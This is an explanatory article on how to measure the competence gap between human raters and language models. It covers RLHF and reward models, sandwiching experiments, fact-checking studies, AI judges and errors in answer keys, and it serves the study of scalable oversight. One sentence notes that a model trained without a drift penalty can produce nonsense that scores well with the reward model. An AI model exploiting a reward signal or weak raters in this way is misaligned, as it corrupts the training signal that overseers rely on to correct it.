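# Measuring the Competence Gap Between Human Raters and Language Models

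## What raters do, and what a competence gap is

Companies that build language models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models write. They use these judgements to train the models, evaluate them, or both. This works best when the rater is better at the task than the model, which is no longer true for some tasks. The competence gap is the model's accuracy minus the rater's on the same items under stated conditions, so it is positive when the model is more accurate. Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how people can supervise a system more capable than they are.

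The hard parts of measuring a competence gap are deciding which accuracy to subtract from which and finding the correct answers to questions on which the model may be the best available source.

### How a judgement becomes a training signal

Raters' judgments enter training mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a second model predicts raters will prefer. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) traces the method from 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues to InstructGPT, in which OpenAI applied it to large language models.

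The rater reads a prompt and two or more outputs, and marks which output is better. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one output, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other, and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers often then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which output won. Raters can also score one output at a time, from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down, but developers usually train on comparisons.

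The output a rater prefers only has to be better than the alternatives shown, so it can still be wrong. Lambert points out that a model can learn from a pair in which both outputs are right or both are wrong. A classroom example in Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* has four outputs for a question about the capital of France: a multiple-choice list, a series of further questions, a full sentence naming Paris, and the single word "Paris". The rater picks the full sentence. Knowing the capital isn't enough to make that choice, because two of the four outputs give the right answer.

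Nobody could read everything a model writes during training, so the developer uses the raters' choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score r. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that raters made. The reward model can then score outputs no rater has seen. The language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that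 without this penalty, the language model can end up producing nonsense that happens to score well.

### Where people still rate in 2026

People are no longer the only source of such signals. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, arrange the sources on a ladder. On the lowest rung, a person supplies an answer, preference or judgement for every training item. On the second, a reusable evaluator such as a reward model applies human criteria to many outputs. Standard RLHF uses both. On higher rungs, the reward comes mainly from other sources, such as a program's behaviour when it runs or agreement among the model's own samples.

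Developers have moved furthest from human rating in mathematics and code, because a script can compare a final answer with a known solution or run a program against tests, though somebody still has to write the solution or the tests. For creative writing, open-ended questions and long tasks with several acceptable outcomes, a script often can't judge the result, so developers use human preferences or models that imitate them.

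AI raters compete with human raters and are much cheaper. Lambert puts a human preference label at about a dollar, sometimes above ten, and an AI label at under a cent. He reports that model-written text has largely replaced human-written demonstrations. For preference data, he says academic studies find AI labels about as good as human ones, yet the leading developers still guard their human labels as a competitive advantage. People also remain necessary for establishing the true answers on benchmarks and for work at the edge of what models can do. Some of the research he cites favours sending the hard items to people and most of the rest to AI, which leaves human raters with the items they are most likely to lack the competence to judge.

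Documents from Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that both companies still use human judgement, but not how much they use. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of workers engaged through data platforms. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists human trainers among OpenAI's sources of training information, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions experienced professionals who created examples of knowledge work. Because creating examples is a different job from rating outputs, these professionals' experience is not evidence about OpenAI's raters. Neither company's training summary gives raters' qualifications,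 time per item or accuracy.

### Answering, judging and finding the error

"Accuracy" can refer to different abilities, and a person may have one without the others.

Answering means producing an answer oneself, and answering accuracy is the share of questions someone answers correctly. Judging means deciding whether a given answer is right, and judging accuracy is the share of given answers someone correctly classifies as right or wrong. Finding and explaining a specific error means pointing to where an output goes wrong and saying why.

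RLHF rests on the premise that judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions for why preference data works. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method's origin to the same idea, that people can often recognise a good output even though writing down a formula for one is extremely hard. It also notes that RLHF research has mostly assumed its raters are reliable without testing them.

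For many tasks, people can judge an answer they could not have produced themselves. Few people can say offhand which two primes multiply to 8,633, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them to check. Someone who could not write a decent poem about a goldfish can still see whether every sentence of one begins with the letter g. A rater may also judge an answer well by looking up a citation, running the code, or trying the answer on a simple case where she knows the correct result.

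The assumption that judging is easier than answering fails when checking an answer means redoing the work. A wrong drug dose looks much the same as a right one, and a reader who doesn't already know the dose has little to go on except how confident the prose sounds. Judging accuracy can even fall below answering accuracy, because a rater who would have answered correctly on her own may accept a fluent wrong answer to save herself the work. In principle she can always answer the question first and then compare, but whether she does depends on how much time she has and what the job pays.

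Finding the error in an answer is a separate task from judging whether the answer is correct. A mathematician may know that a forty-line proof is wrong, because its conclusion contradicts a case she has worked out, but have no idea which line fails. Another reader may spot a real slip in line 12 and reject the final result, which is correct because a later slip cancels the first. A plain comparison in RLHF only requires raters to judge the answers. Written corrections and critiques require them to find the error, which a third person can then check.

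### The gap and its conditions

Written out, the competence gap is

gap = A_model − A_rater

where each A is the share of the same items on which that party is right. A bare figure of "+20 points" says very little, because the same model and the same raters can produce many different gaps.

The choice of test items can change the measured gap even when the abilities of the model and the rater stay the same. Suppose both get 95% of easy questions right, but on hard ones the model gets 70% and the rater 30%. On a test split evenly between easy and hard questions, the model scores 82.5% and the rater 62.5%, a gap of 20 points. With nine easy questions for every hard one, the scores are 92.5% and 88.5%, and the gap shrinks to 4 points. If raters in practice see mostly hard items, the first test is closer to their actual work.

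Who took the test matters as much. In the biological risk evaluations in its system card, Anthropic compares Claude Opus 5 with experts on virology questions. It also uses an RNA design task that a partner company had already given to 57 participants from the top of the American labour market for machine learning in biology. Both groups are well described, but Anthropic does not present them as the workers who choose between Claude's outputs, and a model can do worse than specialists while still doing far better than its raters.

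A rater's accuracy also depends on time and tools. The same person can perform differently with two minutes and no browser than with an hour and a search engine. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques of them, so an evaluator's accuracy on the same summaries can depend on whether critiques are provided. Pay affects accuracy by changing how much effort raters make. A flat fee per item rewards speed, so a low score under that scheme may reflect rushing more than a lack of knowledge. A bonus for correct answers rewards care.

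A comparison also needs to specify the model's version, its instructions, how many attempts it had, and whether it could search or run code. For its biological evaluations, Anthropic reports the highest score among several snapshots of the model to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability, which is sensible for assessing danger. But on the virology questions, the human benchmark is the experts' average score, so subtracting that average from the model's highest score would overstate the gap.

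A usable statement therefore includes the test conditions, as in this invented example. Raters from a named platform answered 55% of 200 chemistry questions correctly, with ten minutes per question, a search engine and a bonus for correct answers. A named model answered 70% correctly, with one attempt and no search, so the gap is +15 points. The right conditions depend on the purpose of the test. Giving raters time and tools helps show what they are capable of, but measuring the quality of their labels requires testing them as they actually work.

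### Why the judging gap is the one that reaches the model

Suppose a rater can correctly answer 50 of 100 questions and the model can correctly answer 80. The answering gap is +30 points. The rater then marks each of the model's 100 answers right or wrong and is correct on 90. The model, checking the same answers, is correct on 85, so the judging gap is −5 points. The two gaps have opposite signs because checking these answers took little effort and the rater was good at it.

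In RLHF, the training signal comes from the rater's choice between outputs, not from her own answer. Her ability to judge therefore limits the signal directly, while her ability to answer matters only so far as it helps her judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) accordingly examines which procedure gets a better reward label from a weaker judge when a stronger model wrote the answer. The judging gap compares the rater's ability to judge, which governs the quality of her labels, with the model's, which shows whether an AI rater would have given better ones.

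The formula above determines how tight the limit is. When raters compare a right answer with a wrong one, they pick the right one in some share q of the pairs. A reward model that fits their choices exactly scores the right answer above the wrong one by ln(q / (1 − q)).

| Raters pick the right answer (q) | Score advantage of the right answer |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | +2.2 |
| 60% | +0.4 |
| 50% | 0 |
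| 40% | −0.4 |

Raters who are right 60% of the time still train the model in the right direction, but the signal is weak, so a developer needs many more labels to distinguish it from noise. The model can therefore become more accurate than its raters. Training goes wrong on kinds of item where raters are right only half the time, which leaves no signal, or less than half the time, which rewards the error. One cause, described in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, is that labelers who cannot follow a correct response may rate it very poorly. Average accuracy can hide this problem. Raters who pick the right answer 90% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest average 80%, but if the reward model can tell the two kinds apart, training still pushes the model towards the wrong answer on the remaining fifth.

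### Ways to measure it

There are six main approaches, and they differ mostly in what the investigator must already have.

- Accuracy on items with known answers compares rater and model directly, and needs an answer key, meaning the labels that count as true for scoring.
- Credentials, such as a degree, a job title or years of experience, stand in for skill that nobody has tested, and need separate evidence that people who hold them do the task better.
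- Agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same label, true or not; it needs a second judge, and then adjudication, in which a better-informed party decides who was right where the two differ.
- Planted errors, which an experimenter inserts on purpose, give a detection rate (the share of actual errors that a rater flags) and need correct outputs alongside them for a false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that the rater wrongly flags).
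- Natural errors, which the model made by itself, give the same two rates under more realistic conditions, but someone with better means than the rater has to find the errors first.
- Statistical estimates do without an answer key, and need several judges on the same items plus an assumption about how far their mistakes coincide.

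## Accuracy on items with known answers

The most direct way to measure a competence gap is to give the raters and the model the same items, score both against one answer key, and subtract. The investigator must first decide how to prompt the model, whether to score people individually or as a group, and which people to include. Two experiments, one on answering and one on judging, give enough detail to calculate how much these decisions change the gap.

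### Answering exam questions

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) made what they believed was the first attempt to have people answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark drawn largely from practice exams for school pupils, undergraduates and professionals. Newer models have long since surpassed the one they used, so its scores are out of date, but the gap is still calculated from scores in the same way.

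Bowman and colleagues wanted to try out methods of scalable oversight, and they used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the result only at the end. This imitates a situation in which a model outperforms every expert, except that somebody can still check the work. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants only chat with the model, not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key instead of experts. Sandwiching requires a positive competence gap between the model and the non-experts, so they had to measure that gap.

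Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each of two tasks, and Bowman and colleagues kept the results of four per task. Each person answered 100 randomly chosen questions alone, without a web search, and a separate 100 with a chat assistant, a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. Participants earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The second task used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, though reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30.

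| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote of four | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, question only | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, after five example questions with answers | 61.9% | – |
| Model, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
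| Experts, earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The three model scores on MMLU come from one model with unchanged weights. In the simplest condition, the researchers gave it only the question and took the answer letter to which it assigned the highest probability. Adding five solved questions before the test question raised the score by 4.7 points. For the highest score, they also had the model write out its reasoning 20 times, used a reward model to select the best attempt, and took the answer that followed from it.

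The people also have two scores, one for the average participant and one for a weighted vote. For the vote, each participant picked an answer and a confidence level from 25% to 100%. The researchers turned each choice into probabilities for the four options, multiplied the four participants' probabilities together, and took the option with the highest product. Someone who chose 25% was guessing and had no influence, because that gave every option the same probability. On MMLU the vote beat the average participant by 8.8 points. Voting helps when people know different things, because those who know the answer agree on it while the others spread their answers across the three wrong options. On QuALITY it added only 1.4 points, probably because nobody had time to read the story and there was little knowledge to pool.

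Subtracting each human score from each model score gives six competence gaps on MMLU:

| Model's prompting | Gap to the average person | Gap to the vote of four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 0.0 | −8.8 |
| Five examples | +4.7 | −4.1 |
| Best of 20 | +8.4 | −0.4 |

The same table therefore supports both the claim that the model was 8.8 points worse than people and the claim that it was 8.4 points better, and neither is mistaken. A developer who collects one label per item gets the average person's accuracy, while one who pays four people to label each item gets the accuracy of their vote. The best-of-20 score is closer to what the model can do, and the plain score measures its performance without any special effort to improve it.

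On QuALITY, the model scores 9.2 to 18.3 points higher than the human raters in every combination, but much of that gap comes from the raters' time limit. Experts with no time limit scored 93.5%, 26.6 points above the model's best score.

### The participant who scored too well

In each group of five, one person working alone scored far higher than the rest, with 84% against an average of 57% on MMLU and 89% against 49% on QuALITY. Both also beat the model's best score. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because a sandwiching experiment needs people who lack something the model can supply. They could not fully rule out cheating, but their other dealings with the two suggested that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

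For an experiment on oversight this is a defensible choice, and Bowman and colleagues list it among their limitations. For measuring a competence gap it is a serious problem, because it removes people on the basis of the very quantity under measurement. Surge had recruited all five through the same process, so a developer hiring from that pool would presumably get some people like the fifth. With that person included, the MMLU average is

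(4 × 57.2 + 84) / 5 = 62.6%

and the gap to the model's best score falls from +8.4 to +3.0. With five example questions the gap is −0.7 instead of +4.7, and with the question alone it is −5.4 instead of zero. On QuALITY the human average rises to 56.7%, which leaves the model ahead by 2.5 points with plain prompting and by 10.2 at its best. How many such people a labelling company could find, and whether their qualifications would have identified them in advance, are separate questions.

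### A hundred questions and four people

All of these gaps carry a large sampling error. An accuracy of 66.0% on 100 questions has a standard error of

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 100) = 4.7 points

so the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 75%. The model's plain score of 57.2% lies just inside it. Even the most negative gap in the table is therefore compatible with no difference at all.

The average person's 57.2% rests on 400 answers, but these are not independent because the four participants tend to miss the same hard questions. The small number of people is a bigger problem. Even if the four retained participants had all scored exactly 57.2%, which would minimize the spread among the five, the fifth person's 84% would make the standard deviation 12 points and the standard error of the average 5.4 points. With only five people, the 95% interval for the pool's average score would then run from about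 48% to 77%. Dropping the fifth person hides this uncertainty by making the pool look more uniform than it was.

The people and the model also did not answer the same items. The people saw samples of 100, while the model's scores come from the full validation set of each benchmark. Random sampling keeps this from favouring either side on average, but it adds noise that a better design would avoid. If both parties answer the same n items, the only ones that affect the gap are those on which exactly one of them is right. Let b be the number that only the model gets right and c the number that only the rater gets right. Then

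gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

In an invented test of 100 items with b = 25 and c = 17, the gap is +8 points with a standard error of 6.4, which is too large to establish which party is better. The same proportions on 1,000 items give a standard error of 2.0, small enough to distinguish an 8-point gap from zero. If the two parties succeed and fail mostly on the same items, b + c is smaller and fewer items are needed. This formula covers one rater, so a claim about raters in general also requires many raters.

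### Judging sentences from Gemini

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used more items and more people, and they measured how well people judge answers. At Google DeepMind, they took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked people to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. The first wave used 475 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, who first completed a short tutorial and a quiz. They could search the web but had no AI help. Prolific's participant pool had passed a filter for general competence that did not test fact-checking skill. The analysis used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

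The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had fine-tuned on fact-checks written by skilled people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and gave a verdict. The answer key was the majority verdict of three raters from a different pool who had special training in fact-checking, so "accuracy" here means agreement with better-trained people, who can also be wrong.

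Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote of the raters on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, and the AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. The judging gap is therefore +12.6 points against individual raters and +7.1 against the majority vote. The second comparison is fairer to the human raters because the AI's verdict was also a vote. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict among the remaining runs, which numbered about 33.

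The scoring also put the human raters at a disadvantage. They could choose "Can't confidently assess", which counted as wrong, while the AI always returned a verdict of accurate or inaccurate. Raters who admitted doubt scored zero on those items, when flipping a coin would have got about half of them right. Counting an abstention as wrong makes sense if the developer needs a label for every sentence, but it lowers a rater's score for reasons other than poor judgement.

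These percentages are not comparable with the MMLU ones. Guessing among four options yields 25%, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 57%. On a true-or-false task, guessing yields 50%, and always giving the more common label yields more. If 80% of the sentences are true, a rater who approves everything scores 80% without reading any of them. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false sentences would show that this rater got every false one wrong.

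### Where people beat the AI

The AI rater's confidence can be measured by the share of its repeated runs that agreed with the majority verdict. This share was 62% or lower on 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The AI rater was right on 60.5% of these and the human vote on 71.3%, a gap of −10.8 points. These figures and the overall scores imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the AI rater was right about 92% of the time and the human vote about 82%, a gap of about +10 points. The overall gap of +7.1 points is the average of these two gaps, weighted by the number of sentences in each group.

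Some reversal was to be expected because the researchers chose the 280 sentences using a sign of the AI's weakness. Choosing the sentences on which human raters disagreed most might well have produced the opposite result. Jain and colleagues also set the threshold at the value that worked best on the same data, which tends to overstate the human raters' performance, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing it. But in new ratings of the same 280 sentences, individual raters without help still outscored the AI, with 67.3% in a second wave and 74.1% in a third, compared with the AI's 60.5%. It is still unknown whether the threshold would work as well on new sentences.

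Developers can use this reversal in practice because they can compute the AI's confidence without an answer key. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's verdict on the confident cases and used the human vote on the other 280, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. A developer who looked only at the overall gap would have wrongly concluded that human votes could not improve accuracy.

### Practice, pay and assistance

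By the third wave, raters from the same pool had done more fact-checking, for this study and for other teams. Individuals working alone on the full set scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The AI rater was unchanged, so its lead over individuals shrank from 12.6 to 5.0 percentage points. The majority vote reached 85.8%, 1.9 points below the AI rater.

It is unclear how much practice improved the majority vote. Jain and colleagues give the first wave's majority accuracy as 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix, so the vote improved by either 5.2 or 1.1 points. Individual accuracy rose by 7.6 points, but this may not be due to learning. The researchers compared waves of people from one pool, and weaker raters may have dropped out between waves. Raters also completed about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave and about 13 in the third, and spending longer on each sentence may have improved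 their accuracy without any learning. The third-wave pace is an average over several groups, some of which also had AI output to read.

Paying raters for accuracy made less difference. On the 280 difficult sentences, Jain and colleagues offered some unassisted raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. These raters scored 68.9%, against 67.3% for those without the offer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the sentences that the AI had got wrong, raters offered the bonus were more accurate, at 67.1% against 61.4%, but this difference was only just statistically significant. Raters' errors on this task seem to have come mostly from something other than a lack of effort, though a different kind of bonus might have had more effect.

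The researchers also showed raters parts of the AI's fact-check. In the second wave, search results and selected quotations raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right and hurt when it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. By the third wave, the quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. When raters can see a model's verdict, their accuracy partly reflects the model's, so it can't be used to compare the two.

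### Whether a judge needs to know the answer

Answering accuracy is easy to test wherever an exam with an answer key exists, so it would be useful if it predicted judging accuracy. The clearest evidence on this link comes from language models, because an experimenter can have the same model answer every question and judge answers to it.

For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues wrote 160 business and finance questions with help from financial professionals and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200. Human experts marked each of the 1,200 answers right or wrong, which also showed which questions each model could answer. Five of the models then served as judges. In one test, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the right one. The judge was given no reference answer, its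 own answer as the reference, or a reference written by a person.

The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance: 1 is perfect agreement with the experts, and 0 is what chance would produce. In a balanced choice between two options with no ties, a kappa of 0.30 means picking the right one 65% of the time. These are the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Questions that GPT-4o had itself | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
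| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a reference, the judge was far less reliable on questions it could not answer, and it was even less reliable when it relied on its own wrong answer. A correct reference restored most of the agreement. The other four judges showed broadly the same pattern. Agreement for Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, fell to −0.08 (no better than chance) on the questions it had got wrong, and rose to 0.75 with a human-written reference.

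Difficulty may partly explain the result, since questions a model fails are harder and answers to them may be harder for anyone to judge. But the recovery with a reference suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, because the questions and candidate answers stayed the same. The reference had to be correct to help, and a wrong one was worse than none. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together reached a kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers once people had verified them, and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong.

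The human experts had the same reference solutions while marking, so some of the recovered agreement may come from the judge and the experts comparing answers with the same text. A judge with the solution also has an easier job than a rater usually does, since it only has to check whether two answers match.

In a newer experiment, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found a similar result with a different method. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they inserted errors into a strong model's answers to difficult prompts in areas such as code and mathematics. A small model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to repair each answer twice, once with an explanation of the fix and once without. The researchers selected the cases where only the repair with the explanation worked, so they knew which response was better. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model, picked the better response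 in 87.7% of the cases where it could repair the error without the explanation, and in 72.2% of the cases where it needed the explanation.

Harder errors could account for part of this difference too, but another comparison in the study holds the items fixed. On the cases that Qwen3-8B had failed to repair without help, Qwen picked the better response 67.6% of the time, and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 81% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also produced the answer key for all these figures by comparing each repair with the correct fix and deciding whether it had worked. Its verdicts agreed well with human ones on a sample of the inserted errors, with a kappa of 0.81. Both judging results are compatible with a model having some skill at judging repairs to errors it can't fix. On such errors, one judge chose correctly 72.2% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

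### From AI judges to people

Reference answers also help people, though perhaps less than they help models. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave graders what they call privileged information, meaning material that the model under test doesn't see, such as a worked solution or marking guidelines. On 136 comparisons of answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, worked solutions raised the correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's grades and those of human experts by 0.37, to 0.71. On Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, the extra information brought both human and AI graders closer to the average human grade, and the AI graders gained more.

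That comparison is the most direct evidence here that the finding carries over, but it is limited. The target on Vibe-Eval was the average vote of five people, which may differ from the truth. The researchers also had a model write some of the guidelines from the same human ratings, so following those guidelines would in itself bring a grader closer to the average. Zhou and colleagues also did not split the human results by whether each person could have answered the question, the split that made the AI results informative.

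Jain and colleagues' results loosely fit the same pattern. Quotations from the web, a weaker aid than a worked solution, helped their raters in the second wave but stopped helping once the raters had more experience, as one would expect if practised raters could find the evidence themselves. There is less data on open-ended technical answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people make the same pairwise choices as their AI judges, but gave up because the responses were too long and the subjects too varied for the annotators to judge reliably.

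Human raters may perform differently from AI judges. The AI judges in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment had no search engine, whereas a person can often look up what she doesn't know. A model also tends to repeat its own mistakes when it judges, and all five judges on average wrongly approved their own incorrect answers more often than those of other models. A human rater is less likely to share the output's particular error because she didn't write it. But unlike a model, she gets tired.

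A direct test on people is simple to design. Each rater judges outputs on a set of questions, with no feedback, and afterwards answers the same questions herself. The order matters, because a rater who answers first goes on to judge with her own solution in hand. If a is the share of questions she answers correctly, her judging accuracy is

J = a × J_can + (1 − a) × J_cannot

where J_can is her judging accuracy on the questions she can answer and J_cannot her accuracy on the rest. If those two rates are the same for different raters, a difference in answering accuracy turns into a difference in judging accuracy multiplied by J_can − J_cannot.

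Gemini 3 Flash's rates, used here only for illustration, give a multiplier of 0.877 − 0.722, or about 0.16. With that multiplier, the 27-point gap between the excluded MMLU participant and the other four would become a gap of about 4 points in judging accuracy. If raters are right 95% of the time when they know the answer and guess between two options when they don't, the multiplier is 0.45 and the gap would be about 12 points.

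## When the answer key is wrong

Accuracy is measured as the rate of agreement with an answer key. If the key is wrong on an item, a rater or model that answers correctly loses the point, and one that makes the same mistake as the key gains it. A modest number of such errors can shrink the measured competence gap or reverse it.

### Where keys come from

Some keys come from individual experts. For FrontierMath, the research institute Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, mathematicians write the problems and answers, and other mathematicians review them. Other keys come from panels, such as the three trained fact-checkers whose majority verdict Jain and colleagues treated as the truth. In programming, the key is often a set of tests. In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix reported faults in open-source Python projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes the tests that came with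 the developers' own fix, along with tests that check whether everything else still works. The tests run automatically, but people wrote them to check one particular fix.

Errors in an answer key matter more as the test taker gets more accurate. Suppose 5% of a key's true-or-false labels are wrong, and these errors are independent of the test taker's own. Even a perfect model would then score only 95%. The key would be wrong in about one in nine of its disagreements with a rater whose true accuracy is 70%, but in nearly three-quarters of its disagreements with a model whose true accuracy is 98%. The people who made the key would have trouble noticing its errors, because the model's correct answers would look like mistakes to them.

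### Errors unrelated to either party

The simplest case has two possible labels and a key that is wrong at rate e, independently of both parties. A party with true accuracy A matches the key in two ways. Either both are right, or both are wrong, since with only two labels two wrong answers must be the same. The measured score is therefore

score = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = A(1 − 2e) + e

The final e is the same for both parties and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

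measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

If the model's true accuracy is 95%, the rater's is 80%, and the key's error rate e is 10%, the measured scores are 86% and 74%, so the true gap of 15 points shrinks to 12. If e is known, dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2e gives the true gap. The sign of the measured gap is correct as long as the key is right more than half the time.

The shrinkage makes a gap harder to detect. If only one party is right on an item, only one matches the key, even when the key is wrong. The number of items on which the parties' scores differ therefore stays the same, and the sampling error stays nearly the same, but the gap shrinks to 80% of its size. An investigator needs about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many items to detect it.

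If a question has k answer options and wrong answers are spread evenly among the incorrect ones, the multiplier becomes 1 − ek/(k − 1), which is 0.87 for four options and e = 10%. For a mathematics problem whose answer is a large number, two wrong answers almost never coincide, so the multiplier is close to 1 − e.

### Errors that one party shares

Independence is often a poor assumption. If the raters and the people who made the key went to the same schools and read the same outdated guideline, they tend to get the same items wrong. Suppose the true accuracies are still 95% and 80% and the key is still wrong on 10% of items, but the rater now makes the key's mistake on every one of those items and the model gets them all right.

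| Share of items | Key | Rater | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | wrong | wrong, scores a point | right, scores nothing |
| 10% | right | wrong | right |
| 5% | right | right | wrong |
| 75% | right | right | right |

The rater now scores 90% and the model 85%, so a true gap of +15 points appears as −5. Collecting more items won't correct this, because the error is in the key.

Both cases follow from one formula. On an item with a wrong label, every right answer scores as wrong and every wrong answer as right, so the gap on those items counts backwards. If g is the true gap on the wrongly labelled items alone, then

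measured gap = true gap − 2eg

When the errors are independent, g equals the overall gap, which gives the multiplier 1 − 2e again. In the table, g is +100 points, and the formula reduces the gap by 20 points. If the model learned from the same labels as the key, it may repeat the key's mistakes where a careful rater would not. In that case g is negative, and the measured gap is too large in the model's favour.

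### How often keys are wrong

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked four datasets in which each label says whether a text is factually consistent with a source passage. They drew 160 random items from each and had four language models, now long out of date, label them again. The models' combined verdict differed from the original label on 17.5% to 39.4% of items, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers then relabelled every disputed item without seeing either the original label or the models' verdict, and discussed the items they disagreed on. They found the original label wrong on 6.2% of items in the best dataset and 21.2% in the worst. In one such error, the passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but "She is the nominee in 2016" was labelled inconsistent with it.

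The average error rate across the four datasets was about 13%, high enough to test the formula for independent errors on real scores. The researchers had trained DeBERTa-v3, a small model, on other items from the same datasets, using the original labels.

| | Accuracy on the corrected key | Expected score on the original key, if errors were independent | Actual score on the original key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
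| GPT-4 | 83% | 74% | 73% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 73% | 67% | 76% |

GPT-4's score on the original key is close to what it would be if its errors were independent of the key's errors. DeBERTa-v3 scored nine points higher than independent errors would produce, presumably because it had learned the original labellers' mistakes from their labels. It beat GPT-4 by three points on the original key but lost by ten on the corrected one. A human rater trained by the people who made the key could well have the same advantage on the original key.

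The corrected key is also biased, because GPT-4 and other models were used to select which items to recheck. Nobody rechecked items where the models agreed with a wrong key, and correcting those items would have lowered the models' scores. Because these errors were missed, the 6.2% and 21.2% probably understate the error rates in the samples.

Nahum and colleagues also had minimally qualified crowd workers label 100 items per dataset. The workers' majority vote did little better than chance against either the original or the corrected key. Correcting the key hardly changes such a score, since a rater who is right half the time on true-or-false items scores 50% whatever e is. The models' scores rose with the corrected key, so their measured lead over these workers grew.

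A second audit, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), examined 4,917 items in which the task is to pick a word's sense from the list in WordNet, a lexical database. For example, "study" in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth" could mean the investigation or the written report. The answer key gave the investigation as correct, but the next sentence mentions "the report", and all three expert reviewers chose the written report.

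Another team had already corrected this key once. To find the remaining errors, Philippov and colleagues had eight variants of GPT-5.5 answer every item. On 363 items, at least six of the eight gave an answer that differed from the key, and the researchers sent these items to three professional lexicographers. The lexicographers worked independently and did not know which sense the key gave, although the screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or models had favoured. A sense needed two of the three votes. The researchers changed 211 labels, confirmed 96 and dropped 56 items because the experts could not answer them or reached no majority.

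Nobody reviewed the other 4,554 items, and the researchers rightly decline to give an error rate for the whole set. They scored the same predictions against all three versions of the key. SANDWiCH is a specialised system for this task.

| | Original key | After the first correction | After the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

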